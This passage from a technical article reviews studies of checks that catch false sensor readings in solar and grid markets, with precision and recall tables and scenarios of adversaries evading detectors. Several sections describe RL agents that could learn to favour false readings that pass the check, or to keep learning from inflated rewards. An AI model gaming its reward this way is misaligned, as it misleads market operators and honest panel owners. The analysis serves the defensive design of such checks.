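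Synthetix tried an immediate penalty. When its price service detected a front-running trade, it raised the fee on that trade to 99%, and the bot lost most of the money. The bot's owner added a check to avoid the fee. The company then introduced a second way to take the funds and, by its account, he gave up. An RL agent would register such a loss immediately and could learn from it, but it could also learn, as the owner did, to look for trades that the detector misses. Because an automatic penalty takes the money before anyone reviews the case, it needs a detector that rarely mistakes an honest trade for a false one.

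## How well physics checks catch false readings

Automatically penalizing false readings or withholding market payments for them works only as well as the test that detects them. The best-documented test for solar power is the verifier in SolarChain, a prototype city market by Ou and colleagues. It catches nearly every report that clearly exceeds a panel's physical limit, but it completely misses several kinds of false report, and its rules would reject some honest ones.

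### The verifier's rules

The verifier computes P_max, the physical limit on a panel's output, from the panel's area, efficiency and response to heat, and from weather data for its city. It flags any report above a threshold of 1.03 × P_max + 25 watts. When P_max is 1 watt or less, as it is at night, the threshold is 50 watts instead. The 40-square-metre panel in the earlier example has a P_max of 4,000 watts, so its threshold is 4,145 watts and the verifier flags a report of 6,000 watts.

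The other rules look for reports that are possible but odd. Most of them use a residual,

r = (report − 0.978 × P_max) / P_max,

which is the gap between the report and the output the verifier expects, as a share of the limit. An honest example panel should report about 3,912 watts, which gives a residual of zero.

- **Recent readings:** the residual differs by more than 0.24 from the panel's residuals over up to 12 previous hours.
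- **Neighbours:** in daylight, the report as a share of the panel's limit is more than 0.32 away from the median for the same city and hour.
- **The panel's own record:** over the previous 24 hours the residuals average more than 0.035 or less than −0.075, and the current one is off in the same direction. Large residuals that alternate in sign also count.

The checks flag any report that breaks the physical limit or the record rule. Disagreement with the neighbours leads to a flag only if the report also breaks the recent-readings rule or has a residual larger than 0.20 in either direction.

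### Results on 36,000 records

Ou and colleagues compared this combined verifier with three simpler checks on a month of simulated records, 34,200 of them honest and 1,800 falsified by a script. One applies only the physical limit. Another flags values more than three standard deviations from the average. The third, IQR/MAD, also flags outliers but measures the normal spread from the middle of the data.

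Precision is the share of flagged reports that really are false, and recall is the share of false reports that the check flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A check needs both high precision and high recall to score well on F1. Flagging every record here would give a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.05, for an F1 of about 0.10.

| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 | False reports missed | Honest reports rejected |
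|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 1.000 | 0.766 | 0.868 | 421 | 0 |
| IQR/MAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical limit alone | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.926 | 248 | 0 |
| Combined verifier | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0 | about 44 |

The counts are calculated from the published rates. The physical limit caught 86.2% of the false reports with no false alarms. The extra rules caught the remaining 248 but also flagged about 44 honest reports. The three-standard-deviation test probably did worst because large false reports inflate the standard deviation, which hides smaller ones, but barely move the middle of the data.

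A purely statistical test beat the one that included physics. Ou and colleagues call the perfect score "distribution-specific", because scripted errors can be unusually easy to separate from honest data. The honest panels in the simulation follow the same formula that the verifier uses, plus some noise. The simulation has no trees, chimneys or broken inverters, so almost any unusual reading is false. The labels are also certain, which they would not be in a real city.

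The combined verifier has an advantage in a dispute because an owner who loses a payment can check whether a report exceeded what the sunlight allowed, but can do little to check a claim that it was a statistical outlier.

Precision also depends on how common false reports are. Suppose only 36 of the 36,000 records were false and the verifier rejected honest reports at the same rate as before. It would catch all 36 but also reject about 46 honest reports, so its precision would fall from 98% to 44%.

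### Which false reports get through

Ou and colleagues also tested the combined verifier on ten further kinds of scripted false report.

| Kind of false report | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 1,800 | 100% |
| Impossible output at night | 1,440 | 100% |
| Out of line with neighbours | 1,800 | 100% |
| Above the limit | 1,800 | 98.4% |
| Short bursts | 436 | 89.7% |
| Sensor drift | 3,068 | 86.4% |
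| Replayed old readings | 2,160 | 65.4% |
| Near the limit | 1,800 | 0% |
| Near the limit, coordinated across panels | 1,945 | 0% |
| Within the limit | 1,800 | 0% |
| Resting on spoofed weather | 1,800 | 0% |

The physics checks catch about 57% of false readings when all eleven rows are pooled, compared with 100% on the original mix. Nobody knows what mix a real market would receive.

The checks fail on spoofed weather because every rule depends on P_max, so a sunlight feed that reads too high lets inflated reports through. It also harms honest owners. If the feed reads 750 watts per square metre when the true value is 500, their panels seem to produce a third less than they should, and the record rule would start to flag them after about six hours. Ou and colleagues warn that agreement between rules built on the same model is not independent confirmation.

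### How much tolerance to allow

The factor of 1.03 in the limit is a choice. Ou and colleagues tried several values, apparently applying the physical limit without the other rules.

| Tolerance factor | Honest reports rejected | Near-limit false reports caught | Above-limit false reports caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.8% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| 1.005 | 0.3% | 42.0% | 95.5% |
| 1.030 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
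| 1.080 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |

The tolerance hardly affects whether the check catches reports far above the limit. Near the limit, tightening it catches more false reports but also rejects some honest ones. With 34,200 honest records, tightening the tolerance factor from 1.005 to 1.000 would catch about 270 more false reports and reject about 170 more honest ones.

Whether the stricter rule is worthwhile depends on how much energy the panels behind the false reports really produce. Suppose all the panels resemble the example panel and each false report claims 4.05 kWh for an hour. If the panels behind those reports really produce 3.9 kWh, the rule prevents about 40 kWh of false supply and refuses nearly 670 kWh of real energy. If they produce nothing, it prevents about 1,100 kWh of false supply. Rejection rates can't show whether the rule is worthwhile because they count reports, not energy.

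### An honest panel in half shade

Suppose a tree shades the example panel and halves its output while its neighbours are in full sun. The panel's meter correctly reads 1,956 watts. The weather data describe the whole city, so the limit is still 4,000 watts. The residual is −0.49, well beyond 0.20, and the reading is 49% of the limit when the city's median is about 98%, so the verifier flags it in the first hour.

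Smaller losses take longer to trigger a flag. If dirt keeps a panel 15% below its expected output through 13 hours of daylight, its average residual over 24 hours is about −0.08, and the record rule flags it.

In the first example of a plausible false reading, a dirty panel produced 2 kW while its meter reported 3.9 kW. That report passes every test in the published rules because its residual is almost exactly zero. The check compares each report with a model of a clean, unshaded panel, and 3.9 kW is closer to the model's prediction than the true output is. If a technician replaced the meter with an accurate one, the verifier would start rejecting the panel's reports.

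A market concerned only with overpayment could ignore reports that are too low. It would then accept the shaded panel's report, but it would still accept the false 3.9 kW report too. The full prototype also has a planning program that can escalate a doubtful report instead of rejecting it, and it adjusts a calibration for each panel over time. Those features might help, but the published accuracy figures come from the fixed rules. Ou and colleagues list shading among the things their data leave out, so the verifier would probably reject more honest reports in a real city than the published 0.1%.

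### A digital twin with a calibrated alarm

A digital twin is a computer model of a real system, updated as new measurements arrive. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues built one for pedestrian traffic in Melbourne. Its alarm score has two parts. One measures how far the latest counts are from the twin's prediction, and the other measures how badly the estimated flows violate conservation at junctions.

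The researchers set the alarm threshold using about 4,400 hourly scores from the second half of 2022, a period they assumed to be free of false data. They chose a threshold that only 1% of those scores exceeded, a method called conformal calibration. If later hours resemble the hours in that period, at most about 1% of them will cause a false alarm, however the scores are distributed. The method does not guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of false counts.

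Foot traffic changes with the seasons, so later hours differed slightly from the earlier ones, and the fixed threshold gave false alarms in 2.4% of hours. A threshold that rises after too many alarms and falls after too few brought the rate down to 1.1%, or about eight false alarms a month.

When five of the 58 counters were compromised and their false counts were coordinated to look like real flows, the twin took a median of 31 hours to raise the alarm with the conservation rule and 95 hours without it. Against an adversary that knew the whole detector and optimised the false counts to evade it, the twin took 64 hours with the rule. Without the rule, the median attack went undetected for the entire week of the test.

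To test whether physics was responsible, the researchers replaced the street map with a network that simply linked nearby places. The twin still detected simple falsifications almost as well, but it reduced the worst damage an adversary could do by only 9%, compared with 39% with the street map. An adversary can imitate the tendency of nearby counts to rise and fall together more easily than it can satisfy a conservation law on the real streets. However, giving conservation a very large weight made the twin fit the actual counts badly.

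Slow changes were still hard to detect. When false counts rose gradually over 30 days, the twin missed 26% of cases throughout the week of observation, and every other method in the comparison missed more.

During the pandemic, foot traffic fell by about 90%. No one had tampered with the counters, yet the twin raised an alarm in 42% of the hours of the first month, compared with 83% for a conventional fixed threshold. The adaptive threshold adjusted to the new conditions in 19 days, while the fixed one never recovered. Heavy snow on every panel in a city might cause similar false alarms in a solar verifier.

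If a lasting falsification keeps setting off the alarm, the adaptive threshold rises, so a system that learns to accept unusual readings during a pandemic could also learn to accept fraudulent ones. An operator would have to investigate the first alarms before the threshold rises.

### Comparing a reading with recent averages

The test by Das and colleagues requires much less knowledge of the system. In their experiments, it calculates the gap between each measurement and its predicted value, and flags the measurement if that gap differs too much from the average of the last 20 gaps.

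In three simulated runs with a pendulum balancing on a cart, a physics check flagged 82–86% of the measurements taken under attack, with false alarms on 1–2% of the others. A CUSUM test, which adds up small deviations until they pass a threshold, flagged 30–48%, with slightly more false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CUSUM, which is meant to raise the first alarm quickly, not to mark every false measurement.

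The test stops detecting errors that stay constant, which matters for badly calibrated meters. Suppose the gap jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there. At first the average of the last 20 gaps is 0.5, so the current gap exceeds the average by 9.5 and the test reacts. Twenty measurements later the average is also 10, and the difference is zero. In the version used in the paper's theorems, an error that has been constant for three measurements cancels out of the formula completely, so the guarantee against missed detections can't cover constant errors, however large.

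Das and colleagues explicitly exclude adversaries who stay below the threshold. They also report the usual trade-off that a higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. A false-alarm rate per measurement is hard to interpret unless we know how often the system measures. In SolarChain's market of 50 panels reporting hourly, a 1% rate would mean 12 false alarms a day, compared with about 1.5 for the combined verifier.

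### Probing the system

All these checks passively examine incoming readings. A test move, like the one Andersson and Dán's controller makes when a sensor is suspect, could expose false reports that passive checks miss. A dead panel whose meter shows a plausible 3.9 kW would pass the SolarChain verifier, but it could not respond if an operator commanded it to halve its output.

*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to companies that run many small solar installations and batteries as one power plant. Such a company usually has no map of the local grid. It makes small, secret changes to the output of some devices and looks for the effect on the voltage at other devices.

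Suppose the company has estimated from earlier responses that each extra kilowatt raises the voltage at one meter by 0.02 volts. It changes a battery's output by +5, −5, −5 and +5 kW, so it expects voltage changes of +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 volts. An accurate meter shows +0.12, −0.09, −0.11 and +0.08. The company multiplies each observed change by the expected one and adds the results, which gives 0.040. Fabricated changes of +0.05, +0.06, −0.04 and −0.05 give −0.002. The company raises an alarm when the total is too low.

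Algikar and colleagues tested this on simulated grids with 13 and 123 buses. The defender had to name the type of attack (false measurements, altered commands or blocked data) while the attacker's behaviour shifted, the grid's connections changed, or both. The score was the average F1 across types.

| Method | 13 buses | 123 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, best learned version | 0.65–0.71 | 0.70–0.72 |
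| Probing with random changes | 0.61–0.67 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Tests for unusual residuals | 0.00–0.17 | 0.16–0.27 |

Guessing among three equally common types would score about 0.33, so the residual tests did worse than guessing. They are a weak comparison because they were built to detect a problem, not to identify its type. Random changes are a better comparison for the learned version, in which an RL agent chooses the size of the changes with guidance from a model of the attacker. On the small grid, the learned version scored only about 0.03 to 0.05 higher than random changes, less than the variation between runs, so most of the benefit there seems to come from making changes at all rather than from learning what size to make them.

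A meter with a constant error still passes this check, just as it passes the test of recent averages. Probing also takes up some of the available control over the equipment, and the probing signal has to stay secret. Algikar and colleagues leave the case of an attacker who tries to cancel or imitate the signal for future work.

In the longer attacks that Andersson and Dán simulated, every method they compared with their own let the pendulum fall in all 50 runs. One of these methods ignored every sensor after an alarm and relied on predictions, which drifted further from reality as the attack went on. Disabling only the suspicious sensors avoided this drift but left the controller with noisier information.

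### Field data and adversaries that adapt

| Check | Data | False readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | Simulated panels, historical city weather | Scripted |
| Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues | Real pedestrian counts | Added by the researchers, some optimised against the detector |
| Das and colleagues | Simulated pendulum | Generated by a fixed random process |
| Andersson and Dán | Simulated pendulum | Scripted |
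| Algikar and colleagues | Simulated grids | Attacker shifts its behaviour but does not imitate the secret signal |

Only the Melbourne study used field measurements, and only its adversary searched for false readings that the detector would miss. No study in the table tested a check on naturally occurring false readings with known causes. Collecting such data would be expensive because someone would have to visit each suspicious meter and find out what was wrong.

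None of the five tested a check with an agent that earns reward from the readings that pass. Suppose 100 panels have meters that read too high, and a check catches 86 of them. An agent that can choose among panels would gain nothing from those 86, but it could learn to favour the other 14, which still earn it too much reward. A catch rate measured on a fixed set of false readings therefore overstates the protection once an agent starts to learn.

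### Where to put the check

A designer can place a check before the agent sees a reading, inside the agent's reward, or at settlement, when the market pays.

The most direct option is to filter readings before they affect the reward. SolarChain excludes rejected reports before it calculates supply, so they can't create tradable energy or rewards. The designer still has to decide what the agent should see instead. If the example panel reports 6 kW, replacing the report with zero discards up to 4 kW of real output. Capping it at the 4 kW limit keeps the real output, but credits 4 kW even to a panel that produces nothing. An estimate from neighbouring panels may be closer, and resembles Everitt and colleagues' proposal to base the reward on beliefs about the true state. Whichever replacement is used, a false reading that passes the filter can't be distinguished from a true one and earns full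 reward.

A check inside the reward subtracts points for relying on suspicious readings but leaves the readings unchanged, so the agent can see that something is wrong and plan for it. SolarChain-Eval, by Ou and colleagues, gives the agent both the reported generation and the verified part. A penalised agent can learn from the gap between them when to hold back, but an unpenalised agent could equally use it to learn when false supply is plentiful. Because a penalty affects behaviour only through training, it can't adjust the policy to new kinds of false reading that appear after training stops. It also passes on the check's mistakes, so an agent trained with the SolarChain verifier might learn to avoid shaded panels whose readings are correct.

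The language-model auditor in SolarChain-Eval occupied another position, between the agent's decision and the market, but it had no new evidence about the meters.

Settlement comes last and allows the most time for checks, since a market can wait for a second meter, an inspection or an appeal before it pays. SolarChain supports this with a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so later changes can be detected. All 144,721 entries passed this test. But Ou and colleagues write that a later layer "cannot repair a compromised input." An auditor can use the log to reconstruct why a payment was made, but not to show that the original reading was true.

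By the time of settlement, the agent may also have sold energy that the panels never produced, and another supplier may have had to cover the shortfall. The agent may have learned from the false reading too. Suppose it earned six points for the faulty panel's reported 6 kWh in the afternoon, and a month later the market pays for only 4 kWh. The company's accounts are now right, but the agent has spent a month learning from the six-point reward. The designer would have to correct that reward in the training data and retrain the agent, or prevent the problem by delaying learning from each reading until the market has settled it.
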